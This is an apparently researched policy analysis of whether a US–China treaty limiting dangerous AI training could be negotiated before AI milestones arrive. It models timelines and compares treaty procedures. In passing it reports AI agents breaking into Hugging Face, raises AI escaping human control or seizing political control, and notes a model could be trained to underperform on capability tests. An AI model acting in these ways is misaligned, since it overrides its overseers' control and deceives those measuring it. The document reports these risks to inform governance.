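### Dates for comparison

The forecasts below were made in different months and under different assumptions. The AI Futures Project's August and November forecasts, and Christiano's, assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo's date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which brought it forward from late 2029.

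| Milestone | Forecast | Median | Other probabilities or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | — |
| Automated Coder | Halstead, August 2026 | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on method |
| 99% of AI research automated | METR, February 2026 | About 2032 | — |
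| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Late 2027 or later | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Christiano, November 2026 | — | About 33% within a year |
| AGI as Metaculus defines it | Metaculus, February 2026 | 2031 | 25% by 2027 |
| AGI as the expert panel defines it | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, April–May 2026 | Late 2050s; 2050 if it arrives before 2100 | About 20% by 2039; 60% by 2065 |
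| Machines better than people at every task | AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |

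## Would an agreement arrive before the capabilities it is meant to govern?

A US–China agreement to limit dangerous AI training would probably come too late if AI replaces human researchers in 2027, but in time if AI does not outperform most professionals until the 2050s. If the two governments began serious talks today, their chance of signing an agreement in time would be roughly 7% in the fast case and 97% in the slow one. These figures are illustrative and come from a simple calculation explained below. The two governments have not begun such talks.

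In a 2023 report, Oliver Guest estimated how long an agreement would take. A follow-up report that year examined whether that would be soon enough.

### Guest's four years

Under the deal Guest had in mind, the United States and China would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with harmful goals. They would judge the danger by signs such as the computing power a run used, and would use monitoring features in the chips and inspections of data centres to check compliance. They would also try to keep AI chips out of countries that had not joined.

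Guest's estimate was not for a UN treaty. Guest thought other countries had no good way to force the two powers into a deal they did not want. A body of 193 members deciding by consensus would presumably take longer than Guest estimated.

The four years start at a risk awareness moment. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023) defines this as a point after which people are so worried about extreme AI risks that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable". Extreme measures are ones that had seemed unthinkable or that are very expensive, typically costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Either an AI accident or a book could cause such a moment.

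Guest thought it about 90% likely that the deal would require such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries. One country might be enough, because an alarmed government could offer the other something in return for joining.

The forecast then has four steps:

1. The United States and its allies informally agree on what they want from China (60%).
2. Serious talks with China follow (70%). Multiplying the two gives 42%, which Guest rounds to 40%.
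3. The governments sign an agreement about four years after the risk awareness moment, with a 90% range of two to eight years.
4. Within six months of signature, the agreement is fully in force or countries are mostly following it anyway (70%).

All this assumes that elites and the public in both countries are already alarmed, and that at least ten specialists work mainly on securing the agreement.

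The first two percentages are guesswork, because Guest had no suitable data on failed proposals and relied on introspection. The four-year estimate is better supported, because it starts from the 4.5-year average for past treaties. Guest shortened that average mainly because frightened leaders would hurry, but also because language models might help negotiators find compromises. Negotiations could take longer, however, because AI is somewhat harder to verify than many of the weapons in earlier treaties, and leaders might stall while they learned which safety measures worked.

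Excluding the slow nuclear safeguards agreements, the average is 3.3 years. Shortening that in the same proportion gives about three years instead of four.

Guest also defines "serious" talks as ones that would eventually succeed if no catastrophe came first. The four-year figure therefore covers only successful negotiations, and any risk of failure must be included in the 40%.

### The Bristol follow-up

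Guest did not estimate whether four years would be soon enough. A follow-up written under the Bristol AI Safety Centre later in 2023 put the chance of having enough time at 40% or more.

Its author first estimated a 44% chance that policy elites in the United States were already alarmed, and a 54% or 57% chance for those in China (the figure differs between the summary and the main text). If they were not yet alarmed, the author saw a 60% chance that they would be by 2026. The author's instinct was that talks would then take one or two years, but the report uses Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had studied the matter more closely. Setting up inspections would take another six to 12 months, or as little as one to three months with good preparation.

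The author then asked when the agreement would stop being useful. This could happen if AI came to need so little computing power that controlling chips was pointless, if AI took political control, or if the economy came to depend on AI so heavily that governments could no longer risk restraining it. The author gave this last outcome a 60% to 80% chance of happening before "transformative AI", meaning software that could push world economic growth above 20% a year, and expected it about two years earlier. A review of forecasts put the median arrival of transformative AI in 2045, with a 10% chance by 2025.

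The author did not show how these inputs lead to 40%, and acknowledged omitting a needed explanation, but the inputs do give a similar figure. If the alarm comes in 2026, four years of talks and a year of preparation would end in 2031. Economic dependence would close the window two years before transformative AI, so for an agreement to come in time, transformative AI must arrive after 2033. Drawing a straight line between the 2025 and 2045 forecasts gives a 74% chance of that. Multiplying this by the 60% chance of an alarm by 2026 gives 44%, and later alarms would add a little.

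The 44% is the chance of having enough time, not the chance of getting an agreement. If alarmed governments have only a 40% chance of negotiating seriously, as Guest estimated, the chance that they have enough time and negotiate seriously is about 18%.

### What events have overtaken

Transformative AI did not arrive by 2025, but the median of 2045 now looks late compared with many forecasts. On the AI Futures Project's timetable, governments would not have time for even the shortest negotiation Guest considers plausible.

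The Bristol report also listed events that might alarm policymakers by 2026, including a big jump in ability, such as a GPT-5 or GPT-6, and incidents in which AI systems acted on their own in harmful ways. Both have happened. OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The political response has been much smaller than the report imagined. Its main results are the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Wu (2026) wrote in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement gave few details, although some experts thought the new working groups could stop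 problems from escalating. Scott Bessent said in November that the need to manage new areas of risk would grow as the technology advances, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

None of this is extreme in Guest's sense. An incident channel is a modest step, and Trump still opposes global rules. The people who set US AI policy have probably not had a risk awareness moment, even if many of their advisers have. It is hard to be sure, because the definition requires only that extreme measures be possible, so a government could pass that point and still do nothing.

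Guest gave a 50% chance that the easiest path was for the United States to settle terms with its allies before approaching China, and a 30% chance that it was a deal between the two powers alone. The dialogue is closer to the second path, so it also casts doubt on the first, which Guest thought most promising.

### Redoing the comparison

Guest pictured the time to an agreement as roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the time follows a normal bell curve. Such a curve has a long tail of slow negotiations. Its spread, σ, follows from the 90% range:

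σ = ln(8/2) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.42

With a median time to signing of four years, the chance that governments have signed is 5% by the end of year two, 25% by the end of year three and 70% by the end of year five.

Suppose the arrival of an AI capability also follows a lognormal curve, and that the two dates are independent. The chance that the agreement comes first is then

P = Φ((ln m_AI − ln m_treaty) / √(σ_AI² + σ_treaty²))

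Each m is a median in years from today, each σ is a spread, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability.

For the fast case, Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, so a median of one year is about the latest their forecast allows. For the spread, the example uses Daniel Kokotajlo's August forecast in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030, which fits a lognormal curve with σ of about 0.85. The calculation is

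(ln 1 − ln 4) / √(0.85² + 0.42²) = −1.39 / 0.95 = −1.46

and Φ(−1.46) is about 7%.

The middle case uses METR's date of about 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and applies the same spread. The slow case uses the expert panel's AGI forecast, with a median in the late 2050s and a spread of about 1.0, which roughly matches the panel's other percentages.

| Milestone | Median, years from now | Talks start now | Talks start in a year | Talks start now, but take three years |
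|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 1 | 7% | 4% | 12% |
| 99% of AI research automated | 5.5 | 63% | 54% | 74% |
| AGI as the expert panel defines it | 31 | 97% | 96% | 98% |

The fourth column adds a year to every possible signing date, which makes the median five years and the 90% range three to nine years. The last column keeps Guest's spread but uses the shorter median of three years.

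A one-year delay lowers the chance that an agreement arrives in time by nine percentage points in the middle case, three in the fast case and one in the slow case. The chance in the fast case is already small, and the delay removes almost half of it. Starting early or negotiating faster matters most if advanced AI and the agreement are roughly the same distance away.

The choice of AI forecast matters far more than either. Moving from the fast case to the slow one changes the result by 90 points, while cutting a year off the talks changes it by at most 11. There is some reason to discount the slow forecast. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI experts underestimated it less. The expert panel includes both groups. But 18 months of errors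 are not enough to estimate the error in a forecast for the 2050s.

The table also assumes that serious talks happen. If the chance of that is 40%, the figures for talks that start now fall to 3% in the fast case, 25% in the middle one and 39% in the slow one. With decades available, the main obstacle would be getting governments to negotiate at all, although they could try more than once.

A narrower agreement could arrive much sooner. Governments adopted the convention on reporting nuclear accidents four months after they asked for a draft. If the median were four months instead of four years, with the same spread, the chance of an agreement arriving in time in the fast case would rise from 7% to 88%. Four months is at the optimistic end of the record, and it applies to something like a duty to report AI incidents rather than a ban on certain training runs, which would require much more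 of both countries.

### How much warning will governments get?

The table counts from today, whereas Guest's four years start when governments become alarmed. Guest notes that little time may remain after that point. A disaster caused by AI, or systems that look very powerful, would be most likely to alarm people, and AI capable of either might already be close to causing a much worse catastrophe.

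If so, a forecast that the dangerous milestone is far off is less reassuring than the table suggests. If the alarm always comes two years before the milestone, the chance of signing in time is 5%, whether the milestone arrives in 2029 or 2059. The chance rises to 25% with three years of warning and 70% with five. An early forecast of the milestone helps only if governments act on the forecast without waiting for the alarm.

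An alarming event could also make the talks faster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends writing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks before a crisis, so that governments don't have to start from scratch. This preparation would reduce the median length of the talks, and the last column of the table shows roughly how much difference saving a year would make.

But the event might not produce shared alarm. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* warns that a public that disagrees about basic facts can reframe or dismiss an incident that might once have united it. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports each view, since it reached the Security Council within about two months but did not change the American position on global rules.

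The formula's assumption of independence is therefore doubtful, since fast AI progress might bring both dates forward. Correlation between the dates changes the formula's denominator to

√(σ_AI² + σ_treaty² − 2ρσ_AIσ_treaty)

where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two times. With ρ at 0.5, the middle case rises from 63% to 67%, but the fast case falls from 7% to 3%. This may seem odd, since hurried talks ought to help. In the fast case, however, the agreement wins only if AI is unusually slow or the talks are unusually quick. If slow AI also makes for slow talks, that combination becomes rarer. An alarm helps in the fast case only if it shortens the talks by more than it shortens the time available.

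### Is the milestone the right deadline?

Rules on training have to apply before a company trains the dangerous system, which could be months before the milestone becomes public. Lifland and colleagues see theft as another reason for an earlier deadline. They think if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. An agreement signed after such a theft would have to control a system that several parties already had.

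A late agreement can still be useful in some circumstances. Governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear weapons, and it still helped limit how many countries built them. Rules that came after automated AI research could limit who else developed it or what companies did next, but they would be of little use if AI systems had already escaped human control. In the Bristol report, one author guessed that the chance of a political takeover within a year of transformative AI was above 80%. A takeover that soon would leave almost no time for late rules.

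Governments and companies can also delay the capabilities. The AI Futures Project's researchers want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In the fast case, adding two years to every possible arrival date raises the agreement's chance of coming first from 7% to about a third. That is a bigger gain than shortening the talks by a year would bring. The delay would require the leading American and Chinese developers to hold back for two years before any treaty obliged them to.

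A treaty can also arrive on time but control the wrong thing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes halting the development of superintelligence, and describes its own numerical limits as guesses that need further study. It suggests that such details could sit outside the treaty, as the details of nuclear inspections do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* goes further and argues that unsettled technical details need not stop governments from negotiating. If that is right, governments could start earlier, and the table shows how much difference a year makes.

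The parties to an agreement can tighten a limit on computing power as chips improve, but the limit fails if developers find a way to build dangerous systems with very little computing power. The Bristol author gave this a 20% to 40% chance of happening around the time of transformative AI. If it happened, the parties would need a different kind of rule, and probably new talks.

### Time to build inspections

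Guest expected little delay after signature, because frightened governments would start complying at once and could work out the inspections during the talks. The 70% estimate counts informal compliance as success. Yet *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, argues that countries would want to check on one another rather than trust each other's word, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear arms. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may fear that complying informally would make it lose the race.

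The Bristol report cites two arms control bodies that started work quickly, but neither example shows that binding inspections soon follow signature. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention began verification soon after the convention took effect in April 1997, but the convention had opened for signature 51 months earlier. The nuclear test ban treaty got a preparatory commission in 1996, the year it opened for signature, but has still not entered into force.

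If AI inspections take a year to begin after signature, the chances are 4%, 54% and 96%, as in the table's column for talks that start a year late. If they take as long as chemical weapons inspections did, the median time from alarm to inspection is a little over eight years, and the chance in the middle case falls to about a third even if talks begin today. Engineers could shorten that wait by developing ways to monitor computing power before governments start negotiating, which is the preparation Guest considered most valuable.

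## Which procedures let a treaty body decide faster?

Some treaty bodies can make new rules binding within a year of their members agreeing on them. But most of the procedures that allow this must first be created by a treaty, and no treaty yet limits the development of advanced AI. A voting rule, a bold chair, provisional application or an expiry date could help governments reach a first AI treaty or start applying it sooner. Tacit acceptance and similar procedures could only keep that treaty up to date afterwards, which matters a great deal for a technology that changes every few months.

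### Voting when consensus fails

Many treaties, including the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, require the parties to try for consensus but let them vote if they fail. In 2011 the EU proposed adding pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, to the chemicals that the parties to the Stockholm Convention must eliminate. India still objected when the parties met in May 2015, so they held the first vote in the convention's history and approved the listing by a large majority. The vote ended a dispute that could have gone on for years, but the listing did not bind India, which had reserved the right to accept each new listing separately.

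Governments need to agree on the voting rule before they know who will be outvoted. The General Assembly did this for the High Seas Treaty in 2017, when it let the negotiating conference decide by a two-thirds majority as a last resort. The parties to the UN climate convention have failed to settle their voting rule since 1995. If the General Assembly convened a conference on AI, it could set the same two-thirds rule even if Russia insisted on consensus, because the Assembly itself can decide by vote. But opponents can also win votes, as they did when they postponed the shipping emissions rules.

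### Overruling an objector

Where there is no voting rule, a chair can declare consensus even if someone objects. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, did this at the first climate COP in 1995. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Challenges Consensus Rule at Heart of UN Climate Talks* (2013), she opened the Kyoto negotiations over the objections of OPEC members.

In Cancún in December 2010, Bolivia was the only one of 194 parties to oppose the final agreements, and the COP's president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, adopted them anyway. "Consensus does not mean that one country has the right of veto", she said, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010). Third World Network reported that Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, replied that consensus required the absence of any explicit objection. Solón was right under the UN's working definition,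 but Bolivia found no significant support, many of the most vulnerable countries spoke in favour of the texts, and the agreements stood.

The COP's president in Doha tried the same thing on a stronger opponent, Russia, on 8 December 2012. Russia was blocking an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol because of the amendment's terms on surplus emission allowances. Bose's timed log of the session records the blockage at 5:45 p.m. and the adoption of the whole package at 6:46, "all in a flash". Russia protested 12 minutes later, and the president answered that the decision reflected the will of the parties as a whole.

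Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, which had hoped to earn billions from their allowances, retaliated six months later in Bonn by stopping a committee from adopting its agenda. The committee's chair offered to let a side group discuss how the parties take decisions, provided the three countries dropped their separate agenda item. They refused, according to Raman. Artur Runge-Metzger, a senior EU negotiator, told reporters that future presidents would be much more careful about overruling objections.

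The president in Doha may have saved only a few hours of argument, and the amendment then took eight years to enter into force. Overruling an objector, like outvoting one, does nothing to make that state ratify. For an AI treaty, overruling a country could help only if its participation was not essential, and the other governments would have to be prepared for it to disrupt later meetings.

### Tacit acceptance

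Governments found a way to shorten the wait between adopting an amendment to a shipping treaty and its taking effect. Under the older shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it, and many governments never did. The parties to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, adopted six amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

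Under the 1974 version, amendments to most of the technical annexes take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. The standard waiting period is two years, but the IMO's safety committee can shorten it to one. Amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

The IMO still uses the old method to amend its own founding convention. Its members adopted a change to the status of one committee in November 1991, and it took effect 205 months later, in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. Few governments had any reason to resist this minor administrative change, so most of the delay was probably due to inattention. Tacit acceptance works well against such delays because a government that does nothing counts as agreeing.

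Tacit acceptance works less well when governments oppose a measure. The shipping emissions rules would take effect this way, but members have not managed to adopt them. A government that dislikes an amendment can also often opt out, as the United States did with the 2024 changes to the International Health Regulations.

The IMO does not always move as fast as its procedures allow. According to i-law, SOLAS amendments adopted in May 2016 and May 2018 both took effect on 1 January 2020, so the earlier ones took 43 months. The IMO now groups most SOLAS changes into four-year cycles because shipbuilders and crews struggled to keep up with frequent revisions. AI companies would probably ask for a similar schedule.

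### Adjusting the ozone controls

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its controls on a listed chemical without anyone ratifying the change. Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* sets out the procedure:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the available substitutes and the costs.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
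4. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol used both the fast method and the ordinary one at their London meeting in June 1990, so the two can be compared directly. They tightened the limits on chemicals already in the protocol by adjustment, and these changes were in force for all parties by 7 March 1991, eight months after the meeting, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). They added new chemicals by amendment, which states had to ratify. The amendment did not enter into force until August 1992, 25 months after the meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

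The amendment also bound fewer countries. Only 65 parties had ratified it by July 1993. Later amendments had the same problem. The parties adopted one in Beijing in 1999, and eight years later 132 of the protocol's 191 parties had ratified it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007).

Adjustments made the protocol much stricter. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. Through adjustments in 1990 and 1992, the parties turned this into a complete phase-out by January 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. They have adopted adjustments at seven meetings in all, most recently in 2018. By most accounts they have never had to vote, although the possibility of a vote may have encouraged holdouts to settle.

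The parties to a treaty that capped the computing power used to train AI could lower the cap in the same way. The table compares the waits after adoption and shows how much the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow during each wait, at METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months and at the UN scientific panel's slowest estimate of seven months.

| Method | Wait after adoption | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
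|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments, 1990 to 1995 | 8 to 10 months | 5 to 7 times | 2 to 3 times |
| Tacit acceptance at the IMO | 18 to 24 months | 32 to 100 times | 6 to 11 times |
| Ratification (London Amendment) | 25 months | 120 times | 12 times |

If AI keeps advancing at its current pace, tacit acceptance would leave the rules badly out of date. Adjustments come closer to keeping up, but they require six months' notice before the meeting, in addition to the waits in the table. An AI treaty would need shorter periods than any of these.

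The larger limitation is that an adjustment can only change controls on what the treaty already covers. The ozone parties had to add HCFCs, a family of substitute chemicals, by amendment in 1992 before they could speed up their phase-out by adjustment in 2007. Parties to an AI treaty could lower an existing limit on computing power within months, but adding a different kind of limit would require an amendment and a new round of ratifications.

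Governments would also argue over how to count the votes. Until the London Amendment took effect, the two-thirds majority had to include parties responsible for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A similar rule based on computing power would give the United States alone a veto, because it has most of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers. The ozone treaty's current rule would let other countries outvote the United States, which might refuse to join for that reason.

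American law may also be an obstacle. In 2006 a US appeals court held that American courts could not enforce a later decision by the Montreal parties on exemptions for a pesticide. The court saw constitutional problems with letting an international body make domestic law. The case did not concern an adjustment, but it suggests that Congress might have to approve major changes to an AI treaty even if the treaty allowed adjustments.

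### Applying a treaty before ratification

Unlike adjustments, provisional application can work for a first treaty. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from January 1948 and traded under it for 47 years.

The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, shows both the benefit and the danger of applying a treaty before it enters into force. States signed it in December 1994, and it entered into force in April 1998. Most signatories had to apply it in the meantime as far as their own laws allowed, so it had some effect 40 months early. Russia signed the treaty but never ratified it. In 2014 a tribunal still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, because Russia had been applying the treaty provisionally when it broke up the company.

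After such a case, a careful government will limit what it agrees to apply early, or delay signing. A state can also usually end early application by telling the others that it does not intend to join. Still, the United States and China could start sharing incident reports, or hold back from the largest training runs, on the day they signed an agreement. That could avoid much of a delay like the 31 months that the High Seas Treaty spent waiting for ratifications. Compulsory inspection of private data centres would be harder to start early, because governments may need new laws to force companies to admit inspectors.

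### Leaving the details to a smaller body

Governments can put technical rules in annexes and let a smaller group of specialists or officials revise them. In civil aviation, panels of experts work on the details of standards, and the 36 governments on the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization then adopt them by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states disapprove, though any state can give notice that its own practice differs.

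After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the council adopted stronger security standards on 7 December, and they applied from 1 July 2002. This took less than ten months and required no new treaty or ratifications. Governments took more than twice as long just to open the pandemic talks. The council was faster largely because governments had given it the power to set standards back in 1944, and it already had security rules to revise.

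An AI treaty could let a similar body decide how to measure computing power, which tests to run and what an incident report must contain. These details will change often, and most governments lack the staff to negotiate them.

Technical choices can be hard to delegate to experts because they can decide which companies win commercially. If an expert body halved the permitted computing power, it might stop one company's next model and leave a rival's unaffected. Governments would then want political control over the experts. Delegation is easiest when the treaty sets the most contentious limits and leaves the experts to work out how to measure and enforce them.

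### A framework convention with protocols

Governments could agree on a first treaty sooner by putting less into it. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal researchers Villalobos and Maas argue for a framework convention on AI that would leave the most disputed questions to protocols.

Supporters of a single convention worry that the alternative is two rival systems. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety in a way that protected their lead, while China and countries in the Global South wrote a treaty focused on sharing AI's benefits. A single convention could cover both subjects. It would also let governments wait to write specific rules until they understood the technology better. A detailed treaty rushed through now might be hard to amend for decades.

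Villalobos and Maas recognise that vague duties are a serious weakness. Some governments will do only the minimum, and the protocols may come very late. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two main biodiversity protocols entered into force ten and 21 years after the biodiversity convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so the protocol is likely to be slow too.

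The ozone treaties, the usual counterexample, produced binding limits only eight months faster than the climate treaties, counting from the start of talks. The UN Environment Programme opened ozone negotiations in May 1981, and governments adopted the first binding limits, in the Montreal Protocol, 76 months later. The equivalent figure for climate is 84 months. The ozone negotiators took longer than the climate negotiators to agree on a framework convention, which they adopted in March 1985 and which required no cuts, but they then needed only 30 months to adopt the protocol. The larger difference came after adoption, when the Montreal Protocol entered into force within 16 months and the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years.

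Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid to avoid a first agreement with little substance. The convention would set detailed duties, including bans on some highly dangerous systems, and verification rules wherever states already agreed. It would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could reserve market access or other benefits for countries that complied.

The hybrid would be far more useful than a bare framework, but each strong duty makes the first treaty harder to adopt. Villalobos and Maas saw a growing view among governments and experts that some AI should be prohibited, but the United States has since rejected all global rules. Deadlines for protocols are also a weak protection against delay. WHO members, for example, missed the one they set for the PABS annex. Tying market access to compliance looks more promising, because a country that stayed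 out would lose access while the others negotiated.

### Duties that start at a threshold

Governments could also negotiate a duty in advance that takes effect only when a measured threshold is crossed, without the need to call a conference at that point. Agreement may be easier while the threshold is distant and nobody knows which company will reach it first.

Britain, France and the United States used a trigger in their naval treaty of March 1936. They limited the guns on new battleships to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if Japan or Italy had not agreed to it by April 1937. Japan refused, the higher limit applied automatically, and that summer the United States chose 16-inch guns for its new battleships. The trigger saved the parties another negotiation, and it depended on a fact that nobody could dispute, whether both countries had agreed by the deadline. However,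 it loosened a restriction, whereas AI rules would mostly need triggers that tightened one.

Possible thresholds for AI include the ability to copy itself without help, to carry out serious cyberattacks or to do a large share of today's intellectual work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers limits based on abilities like these. Such limits would target the danger more directly than a limit on computing power, and they resemble the safety policies that some AI companies have already adopted. But Finke notes that nobody has defined these abilities in a way that would withstand deliberate attempts to get around the definition.

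Parties could dispute measurements too. If a treaty duty had applied to models with a time horizon of at least 100 hours, OpenAI and its regulator could each have cited a METR figure for GPT-5.6 Sol to support opposite conclusions, depending on how they counted cheating. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test.

The threshold would have to be well below the dangerous level, because inspections take time to begin after a system crosses it. If a measured ability doubles every d months and inspections take L months to begin, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the meantime. With a year's delay and a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold, so the threshold could be no higher than about a tenth of the dangerous level. With a seven-month doubling time, the threshold could be slightly under a third of that level. A lower threshold is safer, but it covers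 more harmless systems, and more companies would oppose it.

Computing power is a more practical trigger than a model's abilities for now, because it is easier to measure. But it is less accurate, since better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power.

### Time limits and exit clauses

A government may sign sooner if it knows it can leave, and agreements with an expiry date have tended to need shorter talks. Finke examines how this might work for a cap on the computing power used to train AI, assuming that NATO's members and China have joined.

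The proposed agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which governments could safely raise the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests.

This reverses the order of the ozone treaties, in which governments first agreed to study the problem and postponed the restrictions. Finke would start with the restriction and postpone the decision on when to relax it, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The first agreement would then be more useful than an ordinary framework convention, but governments would have to accept a real limit from the start.

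Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to respond. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

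These clauses can weaken or end a treaty, as past arms control agreements show. The United States used a withdrawal clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other states still dispute whether its withdrawal was valid. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term. The two governments extended it once by five years, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran out, and the treaty has now expired without a replacement.

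Developers who expected an AI agreement to lapse might also use its last years to prepare for a surge in training, Finke warns. They could stockpile chips and build data centres while staying within the cap, then start a much larger training run the day the agreement expired.

If the parties must renew the treaty by consensus, the expiry date also lets any one of them end it by withholding agreement, whereas repealing a permanent treaty would require consensus. The country closest to a breakthrough would have the strongest reason to block renewal. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the signatories approve the next phase instead. That would stop a minor party from ending the agreement alone, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to the subset.

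## Is it faster to go around the consensus body?

Governments that gave up on a consensus body have adopted arms treaties in 15 months or less, but the largest military powers have mostly stayed out of them. The UN Security Council has acted just as quickly and can bind every UN member, provided none of its five permanent members objects. An AI agreement would need both the United States and China, and no treaty in the table has both as parties.

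| Instrument | Counted from | Time to adoption (months) | Time to force (months) | Major states outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine treaty | October 1996 | 11 | 29 | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Cluster munitions treaty | February 2007 | 15 | 42 | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Arms Trade Treaty | December 2009 | 40 | 60 | India, Russia, United States (signed but did not ratify) |
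| Nuclear weapons ban | December 2016 | 7 | 49 | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Security Council resolution 1373 | September 2001 | 17 days | 17 days | None |
| Security Council resolution 1540 | September 2003 | 7 | 7 | None |

### Treaties among willing states

In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus on modest new limits on landmines. That October Canada held a conference in Ottawa for 50 governments that wanted more. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in 14 months to sign a complete ban. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada deliberately bypassed the UN's disarmament bodies and worked with campaign groups and a coalition of small and middle powers.

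Austria supplied a draft treaty, and governments had to endorse a total ban on anti-personnel mines before they could take full part in the final talks in Oslo. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused and adopted the treaty without American support in September 1997.

Norway copied the method in February 2007, after the CCW's parties had declined to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The governments that met in Oslo set a deadline of the end of 2008 and met it seven months early. The United States stayed away but influenced the text. Its allies wanted to keep fighting alongside American forces, so the treaty lets members join operations with countries that use cluster munitions.

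The CCW's parties kept working on cluster munitions until November 2011 and failed to agree on a protocol, so the two routes can be compared on the same subject. Going around the CCW was clearly faster, but it also contributed to the CCW's failure. Many members of the new treaty opposed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only older munitions, because they feared it would make newer ones seem acceptable. The United States was willing to accept that protocol and has since accepted no treaty limits on its cluster munitions.

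The short durations also leave out the time governments first spent in the consensus body. The landmine treaty took 11 months to adopt, or 45 months counting from December 1993, when the General Assembly welcomed the CCW review that dealt with mines.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can adopt a text that a few states have blocked by withholding consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty this way in March 2013. Five days later, the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China, India and Russia abstained.

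The vote on the Arms Trade Treaty was quick because governments had already spent more than three years on the text. The United States had agreed to the talks in 2009 on condition that the conference worked by consensus, and the negotiators wrote a treaty that the US could vote for. The US signed in September 2013 but never ratified, and President Trump announced in 2019 that it would not. China joined in 2020. Several large exporters, including France, Germany and the UK, are also parties, so the treaty covers more of the countries it was meant to regulate than the weapons bans do.

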